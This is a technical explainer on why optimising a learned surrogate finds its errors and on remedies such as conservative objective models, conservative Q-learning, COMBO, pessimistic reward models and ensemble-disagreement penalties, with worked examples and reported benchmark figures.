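# Penalising a learned model's scores on the samples its own optimiser finds: theory, failures and evidence

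## Why optimising a learned score finds its errors

Many problems in science and engineering involve finding an input that scores well on some measurement, such as a protein that fluoresces brightly or a material that superconducts at a higher temperature. When the measurement is slow, expensive or dangerous, people train a model on past results to predict the score, then search for inputs with high predicted scores. This search has a well-documented tendency to find inputs that the model scores too highly, and some of these are worse than the best input already in the data.

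A *surrogate* is a model trained to predict an input's score and used in place of the real measurement. The *true score* is what the real measurement (a simulator or a human judge) would give that input. *Over-scoring* means the surrogate's prediction exceeds the true score. The *optimiser* is whatever searches for high predictions. It can be a procedure that adjusts one input step by step, a trained policy (a rule for choosing actions), or a loop that generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest prediction. Work is *offline* when it relies on a fixed dataset and gets no new true scores during training or search.

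Much of the harm comes from working offline, where nothing corrects the surrogate's errors until someone builds the final design. An engineer who can test each promising candidate soon learns which predictions were wrong and can retrain the surrogate on the results.

The clearest example comes from design, in one of the tasks in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021). The task uses a dataset of 21,263 superconductors. Each record pairs a design x, a list of 86 numbers, with a score y, the critical temperature below which the material superconducts. The usual approach fits a neural network f̂ to these pairs by minimising the squared error Σ(f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². The goal is then to find a new x with the highest possible true score f(x), without evaluating f during the search.

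In control, the surrogate predicts the results of an action. A *Q-function* Q(s, a) gives the expected total future reward from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. The optimiser is the policy that picks actions with high Q. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives health care as an example. The actions are tests and treatments, and the data are histories of what physicians did, because clinics would not let a partly trained policy experiment on patients.

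For language models, the surrogate is a *reward model*, which predicts how much people would like a given response to a prompt. The optimiser is either a language model trained further to raise that score, or a routine that samples many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

### The optimiser's curse

Selection alone produces over-scoring, even when the surrogate has no bias. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true score of zero, and the surrogate's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each prediction is right on average, but the highest of the 1,000 has an expected value of about 3.2, all of it error. With 10 candidates, the expected highest prediction is about 1.5.

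Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and studied it in decision analysis, where a firm estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. They put the expected disappointment at 0.85 standard deviations for three equal candidates and 1.54 for ten. The figure for 1,000 comes from a formula for the largest of n normal draws in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). The same formula gives about 4.9 for a million candidates, so the effect grows slowly once the pool is large.

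The general result needs neither normal errors nor independent ones. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Call the selected candidate s and the truly best candidate b. Then

f̂(s) − f(s) ≥ f̂(s) − f(b) ≥ f̂(b) − f(b).

The left inequality holds because b's true score is at least as high as s's, and the right one holds because s has the highest predicted score. If the predictions are unbiased, the last quantity averages zero, so the over-scoring at s averages at least zero.

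The amount of over-scoring depends on the candidates. It is greatest when their true scores are equal, because only error then separates them. If three candidates have true scores one standard deviation apart, the expected over-scoring falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and at two standard deviations apart it falls to 0.21, because the best candidate is then usually selected for its true score rather than its error. These values come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after finding a fault in their simulation. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, and copies of the uncorrected page still circulate. Errors that the candidates share also do less harm. If the surrogate over-scores every candidate by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and selection adds no further over-scoring.

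A trained surrogate's errors are rarely independent draws and may be related to the true score in ways that help or hurt, so the numbers above are only a guide. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, checked this on tasks where they had every candidate's true score. They counted a failure whenever the top-ranked candidate's prediction exceeded its true score by more than a fixed tolerance. Some random forests and nearest-neighbour models over-scored up to a third of randomly chosen candidates by that much, yet their failure rate at the top of the ranking fell to zero as the pool grew. These models predict by averaging scores from the data, so they cannot predict anything above the highest score there. Linear models, which can extrapolate, were inconsistent. Two linear models fitted with the same recipe each over-scored about 25% of random candidates, but with pools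 of 1,000, one never failed at the top candidate and the other always did.

The errors mattered if they were among the highest predictions, and average accuracy is a poor guide to whether they are. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can have an R² (the usual measure of how closely predictions track true scores) arbitrarily close to 1 and still rank the worst candidate first.

### Leaving the data

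Screening a list at least limits the optimiser to the list. Gradient ascent has no such limit. It starts from some input and repeatedly moves in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + η∇f̂(xₖ),

where η sets the size of the step. Write the surrogate as the true score plus an error, f̂ = f + e. The gradient then splits in the same way, ∇f̂ = ∇f + ∇e, so every step climbs the error along with the true score, and nothing in the procedure can tell them apart. At the data points, fitting keeps e small. Far from them, the training loss says almost nothing about e.

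In high dimensions, most of the space is far from the data. Trabucco and colleagues point out that the valid designs often form a thin sheet inside a much larger space, and that gradient ascent will leave the sheet if the surrogate over-scores the region outside it. One of their tasks is to choose 60 numbers that fix the body of a simulated robot, using a dataset of 25,009 designs. The best design in the data has a true score of 0.565 on the benchmark's scale, while the best of 128 attempts by plain gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate averaged 0.293. The same method did better on a task of designing DNA sequences eight letters long, of which only 65,536 exist. It reached 0.977, compared with 0.439 for the best sequence in the data.

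In image recognition, an *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gets it wrong, typically by following the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the input. A designer who runs gradient ascent on a surrogate does nearly the same thing unintentionally. Kumar and Geng (2021) draw this comparison in *Designs from data*, though Trabucco and colleagues call the likeness superficial. The difference affects which defences work. One common defence against adversarial examples trains the model to vary smoothly, which makes sense for pictures because a tiny change should not alter what they show. But a tiny change to a protein may well ruin it, and smoothing the surrogate may not help where the true score is itself jagged.

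Kumar and Geng stress that a design that beats everything in the data must differ from everything in it, so the optimiser cannot stay at the points it was given. Their toy example is the function −x² − y², which is highest at (0, 0). If some data points have a good x and others a good y, a surrogate can learn the two effects separately, and the optimiser can combine them into a point better than any in the data. No method could do this if all the data lay on a line parallel to the x-axis. A useful remedy therefore has to let the optimiser move some distance from the data while stopping it from exploiting the surrogate's errors, and the safe distance depends on the data.

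In control the trouble starts earlier, because selection happens during training as well as after it. Q-learning, a standard way to fit a Q-function, trains Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount on later rewards. The maximum runs over every available action in s′, including actions that nobody took in the data. If the Q-function over-scores one of those, the error enters the target for the state before, and the next round of training can carry it further back. An agent that could act in the world would try the over-scored action, get a poor reward and correct the estimate. An offline one cannot. Levine and colleagues describe this as a form of distributional shift: training fits the model under one distribution of inputs, and the act of maximising then queries it under another.

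Sampling n responses from a language model and keeping the one that the reward model rates highest is closer to the original curse, because it selects the maximum of n noisy predictions. But the language model still limits which responses can be selected. Further training against the reward model loosens that limit by changing which responses the language model produces.

### The prediction gap and the true score

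The *prediction gap*, f̂(x*) − f(x*), is the amount by which the surrogate over-scores the selected input x*. It is easy to confuse with the *true score achieved*, f(x*), which is what the designer or patient gets. Expressing the true score as *regret*, the best available true score minus f(x*), is often convenient.

The prediction gap can be bad while the regret is fine, and vice versa. In the example of 1,000 equal candidates, the prediction gap is 3.2, but the regret is zero because no candidate is better than another. With three candidates one standard deviation apart, the gap is only 0.54, but Smith and Winkler's figures imply that the wrong candidate is chosen 27% of the time, and each wrong choice lowers the true score by at least one standard deviation.

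Ma and Zhao report a case in which a surrogate both overestimated the setting it ranked first and missed a better one. The task was to choose among 1,152 settings of a learning algorithm, and the surrogate had been trained only on settings from the worse half. It predicted a score of 0.43 for its top-ranked setting, but the true score was 0.34. That gap is 22% of the range of scores in the task, while the regret was 38% of the range. These figures imply that the best setting would have scored roughly 0.5, which is higher than even the inflated prediction. Lowering the prediction to 0.34 would have closed the gap but would not have helped find the better setting.

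Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimiser's curse can likewise remove the average disappointment without changing the choice. It combines each estimate with a prior expectation of its value, which pulls extreme estimates towards that expectation. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior. But even with a good prior, if the prior and the size of the errors are the same for every candidate, the adjustment shrinks all the estimates in the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged.

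Lowering predictions improves the choice only if it lowers the over-scored inputs more than the good ones. Lowering them too far can also do harm. If a surrogate gives every unfamiliar input a very low score, it will not overestimate the chosen design, but the optimiser will return the best design already in the dataset. A smaller prediction gap is therefore not enough to show that a method finds better inputs.

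Researchers have pursued three main remedies. One is to train the surrogate to give lower predictions on inputs that an optimiser generates, as conservative objective models do in design and conservative Q-learning does in control. Another is to measure the surrogate's uncertainty, for instance from the disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained surrogates, and to discount predictions where it is high. The third is to leave the surrogate unchanged and train a separate model of which inputs are plausible, so that the optimiser searches only among those.

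## The case for penalising the optimiser's own samples

An engineer working offline cannot correct a surrogate with new measurements, but she knows in advance how she will search it. If the search will be 50 steps of gradient ascent from designs in the dataset, she can run the same search during training, see which inputs it reaches, and train the surrogate to score those inputs lower. Trabucco and colleagues used this idea to build conservative objective models. They argue that plain gradient ascent on such a surrogate finds good designs without a separate model of which designs are plausible.

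The training loss includes an added term, the *conservative penalty*, which is the surrogate's mean score on inputs that the optimiser generates (the *penalised samples*) minus its mean score on the training data. Minimising the penalty lowers scores on the penalised samples and raises them on the training data. The *penalty weight*, α, sets how much the penalty matters relative to fitting the data.

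The idea came from reinforcement learning. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) had applied it to Q-functions a year earlier. Aviral Kumar and Sergey Levine worked on both papers.

### Conservative Q-learning

The target for Q(s, a) is now y = r + γQ(s′, a′), with the current policy picking the next action a′ in place of the maximum. Kumar and colleagues begin with the simplest correction for over-scored actions, which lowers the scores of some chosen actions while fitting the targets as usual:

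α E[Q(s, a)], with s from the data and a from μ, + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − y)²] over the data.

Here E is an average, and μ is a rule that picks the actions to penalise in each state. Training evaluates the Q-function only at states in the dataset, so only the actions can be unfamiliar.

This version lowers every action that μ picks, including actions that the data cover well. The second version subtracts the mean score of the recorded actions, which pushes those scores up:

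α (E[Q(s, a)] with a from μ − E[Q(s, a)] with a from the data) + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − y)²].

The effect is easiest to see when the Q-function is a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Let π_β(a|s) be the share of the time that the data take action a in state s. Setting the derivative of each loss to zero gives the new entries:

- without the raising term, Q = y − α μ(a|s)/π_β(a|s)
- with the raising term, Q = y − α (μ(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1)

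Suppose physicians gave treatment A to 80% of patients in a given state and treatment B to 20%, while μ picks B 80% of the time, and α is 1. Without the raising term, A's score falls by 0.25 and B's by 4. With it, A's score rises by 0.75 and B's falls by 3. These last two changes cancel when averaged over the physicians' choices (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2 × 3). If μ had picked treatments in the same proportions as the physicians, neither score would have changed with the raising term included.

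This cancellation matters because the loss cannot check whether a penalised sample is over-scored, since the sample's true score is unknown. The penalty instead uses departure from the data as a sign of possible over-scoring, and lowers an action's score in proportion to how much more often μ picks it than it appears in the data. An action that never appears in the data is a problem because its π_β in the formula is zero, so no squared error counteracts the penalty. Kumar and colleagues assume for their analysis that every action appears at least occasionally.

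The remaining choice is μ. Kumar and colleagues could have penalised the actions of each successive policy, but that would mean evaluating every policy fully before improving it, which is slow. They let μ be whatever currently scores highest:

min over Q, max over μ: α (E[Q] with a from μ − E[Q] on the data) + ½ E[(Q − y)²] + R(μ).

For any given Q-function, the inner maximisation looks for the actions with the highest scores, and the outer minimisation then lowers them. The term R(μ) stops μ from putting all its weight on a single action. If R is the entropy of μ (a measure of how widely it spreads its choices), scaled to match α, the inner problem has an exact solution: μ picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The quantity that training pushes down then becomes

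log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)),

a smooth stand-in for the highest score in the state. With three actions scored 1, 2 and 3, the downward push divides 9%, 24% and 67% between them. If the third action's score jumps to 10, it receives more than 99.9% of the push. An action with a wildly inflated score therefore draws almost all of the correction, without anyone having to identify it.

When actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the sum runs over infinitely many actions, so the program has to estimate it. At each state, Kumar and colleagues draw ten actions uniformly at random and ten from the current policy, and weight each according to how likely it was to be drawn. The uniform draws catch inflated scores on actions the policy does not yet choose. They then update the policy with a gradient step towards actions with higher Q, and repeat the cycle. They train the policy more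 slowly than the Q-function because their theory requires the policy to stay close to the penalised actions.

Kumar and colleagues compared the value that each method predicted for its own policy with the value the policy actually earned, using three datasets from a simulated hopping robot. Conservative Q-learning under-predicted by about 43, 11 and 7. The version without the raising term under-predicted by 151, 23 and 157. A common alternative, which takes the lowest prediction from an ensemble of 20 Q-functions, over-predicted by about 2,500 to 885,000. The comparison covers one robot and doesn't test whether the policies were better, but it does show that the penalty corrected the prediction error it was meant to correct. They also prove that, under stated conditions, a large enough α makes the policy's average predicted value a lower bound on its true value.

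Conservative Q-learning adds only about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm. It also doesn't need a model of the policy that produced the data. Many earlier offline methods kept the new policy close to the old one, and most of them had to fit such a model first, which is hard when the data mix the behaviour of several people or machines. Trabucco and colleagues make the same argument for design problems.

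### Conservative objective models

A design problem has no sequence of states, so the training targets are the measured scores. The optimiser is gradient ascent on the design x.

1. Draw some designs x₀ and their measured scores y from the dataset.
2. From each x₀, take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the surrogate as it currently stands. The end points are the penalised samples.
3. Adjust the surrogate's parameters by one gradient step that lowers its scores at the end points, raises them at the starting designs, and fits the measured scores.
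4. Repeat with new designs and the updated surrogate, for 50 passes through the data.

The loss in the third step has the same form as the loss for conservative Q-learning:

α (E[f̂(x)] over the end points − E[f̂(x)] over the data) + ½ E[(f̂(x) − y)²] over the data.

Step 2 has to run again each time because the surrogate keeps changing. Once training has flattened one false peak, gradient ascent may climb a different one, and the next round of samples will come from there. Penalising a fixed list of bad designs would miss the new peak.

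After training, the final search starts from the best design in the dataset, takes 50 ascent steps on the finished surrogate, and returns the last point. Trabucco and colleagues use the same number of steps in training and search so that the search stays in the region where training has lowered the scores. When they want many candidates, they start from several of the best designs.

Trabucco and colleagues use the same surrogate for every task, an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units each. Gradient ascent needs continuous inputs, so for designs made of discrete letters, such as DNA, they represent each position in the sequence by the log-probabilities of the possible letters.

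### What α and τ mean

An α is hard to reuse across tasks because its effect depends on the units of the score. Suppose a surrogate predicts critical temperatures in kelvin and someone converts the data to millikelvin. The conservative penalty grows a thousandfold, but the squared error grows a millionfold, so an α that worked before now has almost no effect.

Trabucco and colleagues therefore fix a limit on the penalty and let training find α:

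minimise ½ E[(f̂(x) − y)²], subject to E[f̂(x)] over the end points − E[f̂(x)] over the data ≤ τ.

The threshold τ is the largest average advantage that the surrogate may give the optimiser's samples over the data, so a lower τ is stricter. During training, α rises when the advantage exceeds τ and falls towards zero when it is smaller. One version of conservative Q-learning uses the same kind of threshold, with the log-sum-exp term above in place of the mean score on the samples.

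The paper also rescales each dataset's scores to have mean zero and standard deviation 1, so τ is measured in standard deviations. It sets τ to 0.5 for continuous designs, meaning that 50 steps of ascent may raise the predicted score by half a standard deviation on average, and to 2 for discrete designs. Setting τ to zero would defeat the purpose, because gradient ascent with small steps can hardly end at a lower predicted score than it began. The surrogate could then satisfy the threshold only by being flat around the data, which would leave the search no gradient to follow.

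### A surrogate with one parameter

A small example shows how the penalty works. The surrogate is f̂(x) = wx, with one parameter, w. The dataset contains one design, x = 1, with a score of 1, and for x > 1 the true score is 2 − x. The optimiser starts at x = 1 and takes ten gradient ascent steps with a step size of 0.1. The surrogate's slope is w everywhere, so each step moves x by 0.1w and the search ends at x = 1 + w.

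Without the penalty, w = 1 fits the data perfectly. The search ends at x = 2, where the surrogate predicts 2 but the true score is 0.

With the penalty, the loss is

α (w·x_end − w·1) + ½(w − 1)².

Trabucco and colleagues, in their analysis, hold the penalised samples fixed while they update the surrogate. The derivative of the penalty with respect to w is then α(x_end − 1), which equals αw because the search ends at 1 + w. The derivative of the squared error is w − 1. Training settles where the two sum to zero, which gives

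w = 1/(1 + α).

With α = 0.5, w is 0.67 and the search ends at x = 1.67. The surrogate predicts 1.11 there and the true score is 0.33, so it over-scores by 0.78, down from 2. But it now under-scores the data point by 0.33, predicting 0.67 instead of 1.

| α | w | Search ends at | Predicted score | True score | Over-scoring | Under-scoring at the data point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
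| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 1.41 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.8 | −0.56 | 0.8 |

The over-scoring disappears at α = √2 (about 1.41), and for larger α the surrogate under-scores the selected design. The true score keeps improving as α grows, but only because a strong penalty keeps the search near x = 1, the design in the dataset, which happens to be the best one in this example.

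The constrained version gives the same family of answers. The average advantage of the end point over the data point is w(1 + w) − w = w², so the constraint is w² ≤ τ. With τ = 0.5, w is 0.71 and α settles at 0.41. With τ at 1 or more, the constraint never binds, α falls to zero, and training returns the ordinary surrogate.

Reproducing these numbers requires the factor of ½ on the squared error, which is in the paper's loss but missing from its pseudocode. Without that factor, α = 0.5 gives w = 0.8. The numbers also assume that the update ignores how changing w moves the end point. If it accounted for this, w would be 1/(1 + 2α), or 0.5.

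The damage at the data point comes from having only one parameter. Lowering the score at x = 1.67 means lowering w, and that lowers the score at x = 1 as well. Give the surrogate a bend at x = 1 that it can adjust separately:

f̂(x) = wx + v·max(0, x − 1).

The parameter v affects only scores beyond x = 1, so fitting the data point does not constrain it. The penalty pushes v down until the slope beyond x = 1, which is w + v, reaches zero. The search then stops moving, so the penalised sample coincides with the data point and the penalty cancels out. Only the squared error remains, and minimising it returns w to 1. The surrogate then predicts 1 at the data point and stays flat beyond it, and the search returns x = 1 with no over-scoring. This result holds for any α above zero.

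This example shows the method at its best. Neural networks like the one Trabucco and colleagues use combine many such bends, so they have some freedom to lower scores along the optimiser's path while still fitting the data. How much freedom they have in practice has to be tested, but real networks probably fall between the rigid line and the perfectly placed bend. If the true score had kept rising beyond x = 1, the training data would have been identical, so the method would have produced the same flat surrogate and underestimated the scores there.

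### Doing without a generative model

Earlier methods for offline design usually kept the search close to what a generative model of the dataset could produce. Trabucco and colleagues object that modelling the whole set of valid designs is harder than predicting a score. In one of their tasks, a design consists of the 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a simulated robot, and the dataset has 3,200 examples. A generative model would have to learn from those examples what working sets of weights look like in general. They add that generative models often need a different architecture and separate tuning for each kind of design.

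With this penalty, the surrogate needs reliable scores only along the paths that one particular optimiser takes from known starting points, and running that optimiser during training generates as many of these paths as needed. A region of false peaks does no harm if 50 steps of ascent never reach it.

With an ordinary surrogate, the designer must also decide when to stop searching. In the paper's experiments, plain gradient ascent on an unpenalised surrogate could reach good designs after a well-chosen number of steps, but the true score fell as the search continued. A designer working offline has no way of choosing that number. With the penalty, the true score stayed high over a much wider range of steps. If this holds generally, the designer can fix the length of the search before she starts, which is a substantial practical advantage.

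In *Conservative Objective Models For Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a short summary of the method, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues suggest that adding a generative model of the valid designs could improve the search. They also name overfitting on small datasets as an open problem. This is a weakness in the case, since datasets are often small because each measurement is expensive, which is also why the work is done offline.

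### Who generates the penalised samples

Later methods keep the same basic loss but change the source of the samples. Conservative Q-learning draws its penalised actions only at recorded states. But in use, the policy may reach states outside the data, where no samples were penalised. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) fills this gap with a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action.

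They first train the dynamics model on the dataset. They then start from recorded states and let the current policy act inside the model for a fixed number of steps, which produces imagined sequences called *rollouts*. The Q-function trains on this loss:

β (E[Q(s, a)] over rollouts − E[Q(s, a)] over the data) + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − y)²] over a mixture of both.

The penalty weight β serves the same purpose as α. The squared error covers both rollouts and real data, in a proportion the user chooses, so the Q-function also learns about the imagined states from the rewards the model predicts there. The policy then moves towards higher Q, and the cycle repeats with new rollouts.

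When the scores are stored in a table, each score falls in proportion to how much more often that state and action appear in the rollouts than in the data. Yu and colleagues argue that COMBO therefore penalises recorded states less than conservative Q-learning does, because it mostly lowers scores at unfamiliar states. The difference is a little less clear in their working version, which also penalises actions at recorded states because they found that this made training more stable.

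*Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations* (2023) observes that COMBO penalises all rollout data, so an unfamiliar state loses value even if the dynamics model has predicted it accurately. Earlier methods with dynamics models tried to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones by estimating the model's uncertainty. Yu and colleagues tested one such estimate, the largest variance predicted by any member of an ensemble, on two tasks in which simulated robots had to do something new, and found that it tracked the model's actual error poorly. This is thin evidence against estimating uncertainty in general, but it explains why they preferred COMBO's penalty, which needs no such estimate.

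For language models, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses best-of-n selection as the generator. A base model writes n responses to a prompt, and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the penalised sample.

| Method | Penalised samples | Scores that go up | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | High-scoring actions at recorded states, from uniform draws and the current policy | Recorded actions | α on the penalty |
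| Conservative objective models | End points of 50 ascent steps from designs in the data | Designs in the data | α on the penalty, or a threshold τ |
| COMBO | States and actions that the policy reaches inside a learned dynamics model | Recorded states and actions | β on the penalty |
| Pessimistic reward fine-tuning | Highest-scoring of n sampled responses | Responses from a reference policy | β on fitting the data, so a larger β means a weaker penalty |

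These generators differ in how thoroughly they find high scores. Best-of-n selection finds the highest-scoring of its n samples and needs no further training, but it can only find responses that the base model is likely to write. Gradient ascent can move outside the data, but it follows only the local slope, so it will miss a higher false peak beyond a dip in the score. How well a trained policy finds high scores depends on whether its training keeps up with a Q-function that changes at every update, which is one reason conservative Q-learning adds actions drawn uniformly at random.

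A thorough generator is slow. Each update of a conservative objective model takes 50 ascent steps to produce its samples, and each step needs a gradient through the surrogate. This is practical for a network with two hidden layers, but when the generator is a language model, each penalised sample requires generating n responses.

Each method protects best against the optimiser that generated its samples. In the one-parameter example with α = 0.5, doubling the search from 10 steps to 20 moves x to 2.33, where the surrogate predicts 1.56 and the true score is −0.33. The surrogate then over-scores by 1.89, almost as much as the unpenalised surrogate did after 10 steps.

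## The case for measuring uncertainty instead

The conservative penalty works best when the final search resembles the one the designer ran during training. If she could instead estimate how wrong each prediction might be, she could subtract that amount from the prediction and would not have to guess where the final search would go.

A discount for uncertainty can also leave the surrogate's fit to the data unchanged if it is subtracted during the search. In the one-parameter example, by contrast, the penalty that removed the over-scoring also cut the prediction at the data point from 1 to 0.41. In design problems, the designer can also try stronger or weaker discounts on the same trained models, whereas changing α requires retraining the surrogate.

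In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) add that the penalty discourages a policy from taking unfamiliar actions whether they are good or bad. Yet a model can predict accurately for some unfamiliar inputs. If a robot's speed has risen steadily as its motor's torque went from 1 to 5, a prediction for 5.1 is probably sound even though the data contain no example at that torque. A method that measures uncertainty can let the optimiser use such inputs and still keep it away from those where the prediction is unreliable.

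### Discounting by disagreement

The usual way to measure uncertainty is to train an ensemble, whose members often differ only in their random starting weights. Fitting pulls their predictions together at the data points, but elsewhere they can differ, and the size of the difference serves as the estimate of uncertainty. Two formulas turn it into a cautious score:

- the minimum, minᵢ f̂ᵢ(x)
- the mean minus k standard deviations, m(x) − kσ(x)

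Here f̂ᵢ is the prediction of member i, m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the members' predictions, and k sets the strength of the discount.

The minimum is roughly a special case of the other formula. If the predictions of N members were independent draws from a normal distribution, their minimum would on average be about

m(x) − Φ⁻¹((N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)) · σ(x),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The multiplier is 0.6 for two members, 1.6 for ten, 2.3 for 50 and 3.0 for 500. This is the optimiser's curse in reverse, with the lowest of N draws in place of the highest, and it grows just as slowly. By this formula, a minimum would need about 19,000 networks to subtract four standard deviations. Setting k directly is much cheaper. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, used k = 4 and k = 8 on maze tasks, with as few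 as four networks.

An and colleagues apply the minimum to control in a method they call SAC-N. It starts from a standard algorithm that already takes the lower of two Q-functions, and simply raises the number to N. Leaving aside a term that encourages varied actions, every network trains towards the target

y = r + γ minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′),

and the policy moves towards actions with a high minimum. With ten networks on a simulated running robot, the discount was much larger for random actions than for actions like those in the data, and the gap widened as they added networks. So disagreement does pick out unfamiliar actions, at least in this test.

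The bent-line surrogate from the last section shows where the disagreement comes from. It is f̂(x) = wx + v·max(0, x − 1), with one data point at x = 1 and a score of 1. Every member of an ensemble fits w = 1. But v has no effect at the data point, so training leaves it at its random starting value. If those values have mean zero and standard deviation s, the members' predictions beyond x = 1 have mean x and standard deviation s(x − 1), and the cautious score is

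x − ks(x − 1).

The true score there is 2 − x, so the cautious score is a lower bound whenever ks is at least 2. But if ks is below 1, the cautious score keeps rising beyond x = 1 and the search moves away from the data as before. The value of s depends on how the programmer set the starting weights, and we cannot tell from the data whether it is large enough.

Ghasemipour and colleagues derive a similar result for very wide neural networks. For a given policy, the members' disagreement depends on their starting weights and on which states and actions the data contain, but not on the recorded rewards. A smooth problem and a jagged one would therefore produce the same disagreement, even though extrapolation is far riskier in the jagged one.

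### Errors that every member shares

Suppose five models score a new input at 3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9 and 3.2, and its true score is 0.5. The minimum, 2.8, is too high by 2.3. The mean is 3.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so subtracting four standard deviations from the mean gives 2.43 and subtracting eight gives 1.87. Bringing the score down to 0.5 would take about 18, and a discount that large would rule out most good inputs too.

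To see why more models would not help, write each prediction as

f̂ᵢ(x) = f(x) + b(x) + eᵢ(x),

where b is the error that all the members share and eᵢ is the part peculiar to member i. The spread of the predictions measures only the eᵢ. Adding members gives a more precise estimate of f + b, and no information about b. Members trained on the same data with the same kind of network will tend to extrapolate in the same way, so b can be large. The one-parameter surrogate f̂ = wx is the extreme case. Every member fits w = 1 and predicts 2 at x = 2, where the true score is 0, and the ensemble reports no uncertainty at all.

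The optimiser makes this worse. When it maximises a cautious score, it avoids inputs on which the members disagree, so any over-scored inputs it still finds are mostly ones where the members make the same mistake.

In *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Fu and Levine (2021) trained 32 networks on a few points from a sine curve, each with different starting weights and a different random resample of the data. Away from the data, the networks still made similar predictions, and the ensemble put high probability on wrong values. Resampling changes which points each network trains on, but it adds none in regions the data doesn't cover.

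### Training the members to disagree

One reply is to make the ensemble members more diverse. An and colleagues found that SAC-N needed up to 500 networks on a simulated hopping robot, and they traced this to the slopes of the Q-functions.

At a recorded action the members roughly agree, so their disagreement at a nearby action depends on how their slopes differ. Suppose two Q-functions both predict 1 at a recorded action. If both slope upwards at a rate of 1 in some direction, then half a unit away they both predict 1.5, and taking the minimum achieves nothing. If one slopes up and the other down, they predict 1.5 and 0.5, and the minimum falls to 0.5. In general, the variance at a distance d in direction u is approximately

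d² uᵀ Var(∇Q) u,

so the ensemble gives almost no discount along any direction in which the slopes match.

Their second method, EDAC, adds a term to the loss that pushes the slopes apart:

η/(N − 1) · Σ cos(∇Qᵢ, ∇Qⱼ), summed over all pairs of different networks,

where cos is 1 for two slopes in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, and η is the weight of the term. The loss averages it over the recorded actions. EDAC needed far fewer networks on the harder tasks:

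| Simulated robot | Networks in SAC-N | Networks in EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| Running half-cheetah | 10 | 10 |
| Two-legged walker | 20 to 100 | 10 |
| Hopper | 200 to 500 | 50 |
| Robotic hand | 100 | 20 to 50 |

On hopper data from a mediocre policy, adding the extra term raised the score of 50 networks from 7 to 102, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. But on hopper data from random actions, adding it with the same weight cut the score from 25 to 7. An and colleagues also tried rewarding disagreement between the predictions themselves. The Q-values then either grew without limit or fell far too low, because the networks came to disagree about recorded actions as well.

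Diversity of this kind resembles the conservative penalty. When the slopes point in every direction, some member's prediction falls whichever way the policy moves, so the minimum drops with distance from the recorded actions. The designer created this discount by adding a term, and η now needs setting just as α did. The term also acts only on slopes at recorded actions, so it would not directly correct the five models above if their input lay far from the data.

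### Keeping the members independent

In Q-learning, the networks can also lose their independence through the targets they train on. SAC-N and EDAC give every network the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that when a shared target is the mean of the networks' estimates minus a standard deviation, sharing it can turn the penalty for uncertainty into a bonus.

A straight line shows how this can happen. Suppose a line is fitted through two points, at x = 1 and x = 2, and used to predict the value at x = 3. If the algorithm lowers the point at x = 1 by one unit as a discount for uncertainty, the prediction at x = 3 rises by one unit. Lowering a neural network's output for some inputs can similarly raise it for others, and repeated rounds of Q-learning spread the effect from state to state.

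The proposed remedy is to train each network on its own target, r + γQᵢ(s′, a′), and to subtract the standard deviations only when updating the policy. A network that over-scores the next state will then over-score the current one too, so disagreement between the networks builds up along the sequence instead of being erased by a shared target. The subtraction can never raise a score, because a standard deviation cannot be negative.

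They checked the theory on 1,000 small random problems with linear models. After discarding the runs in which training would diverge, they found 221 where shared targets produced a bonus for at least one state and action. On simulated maze tasks, shared targets failed completely with either 4 or 64 networks, while independent targets solved many of the tasks, although the two programs differed by only two lines of code.

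The evidence from simpler tasks is less clear. A shared minimum did as well as independent targets on simulated running and hopping with four networks, but its results got much worse on 7 of 12 datasets with 64. An and colleagues got good results on the same robots using a shared minimum over as many as 500 networks. They chose the number of networks separately for each robot, which may explain part of the difference, but neither paper establishes the cause.

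Training an ensemble's networks independently takes a lot of compute. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried ensembles that need less because their members share most of their weights, but these were unreliable on the mazes. Training 64 separate networks ran at about a ninth of the speed of training one. The networks in these tasks are small, so this slowdown may be tolerable, but it would be a severe problem for a surrogate the size of a language model.

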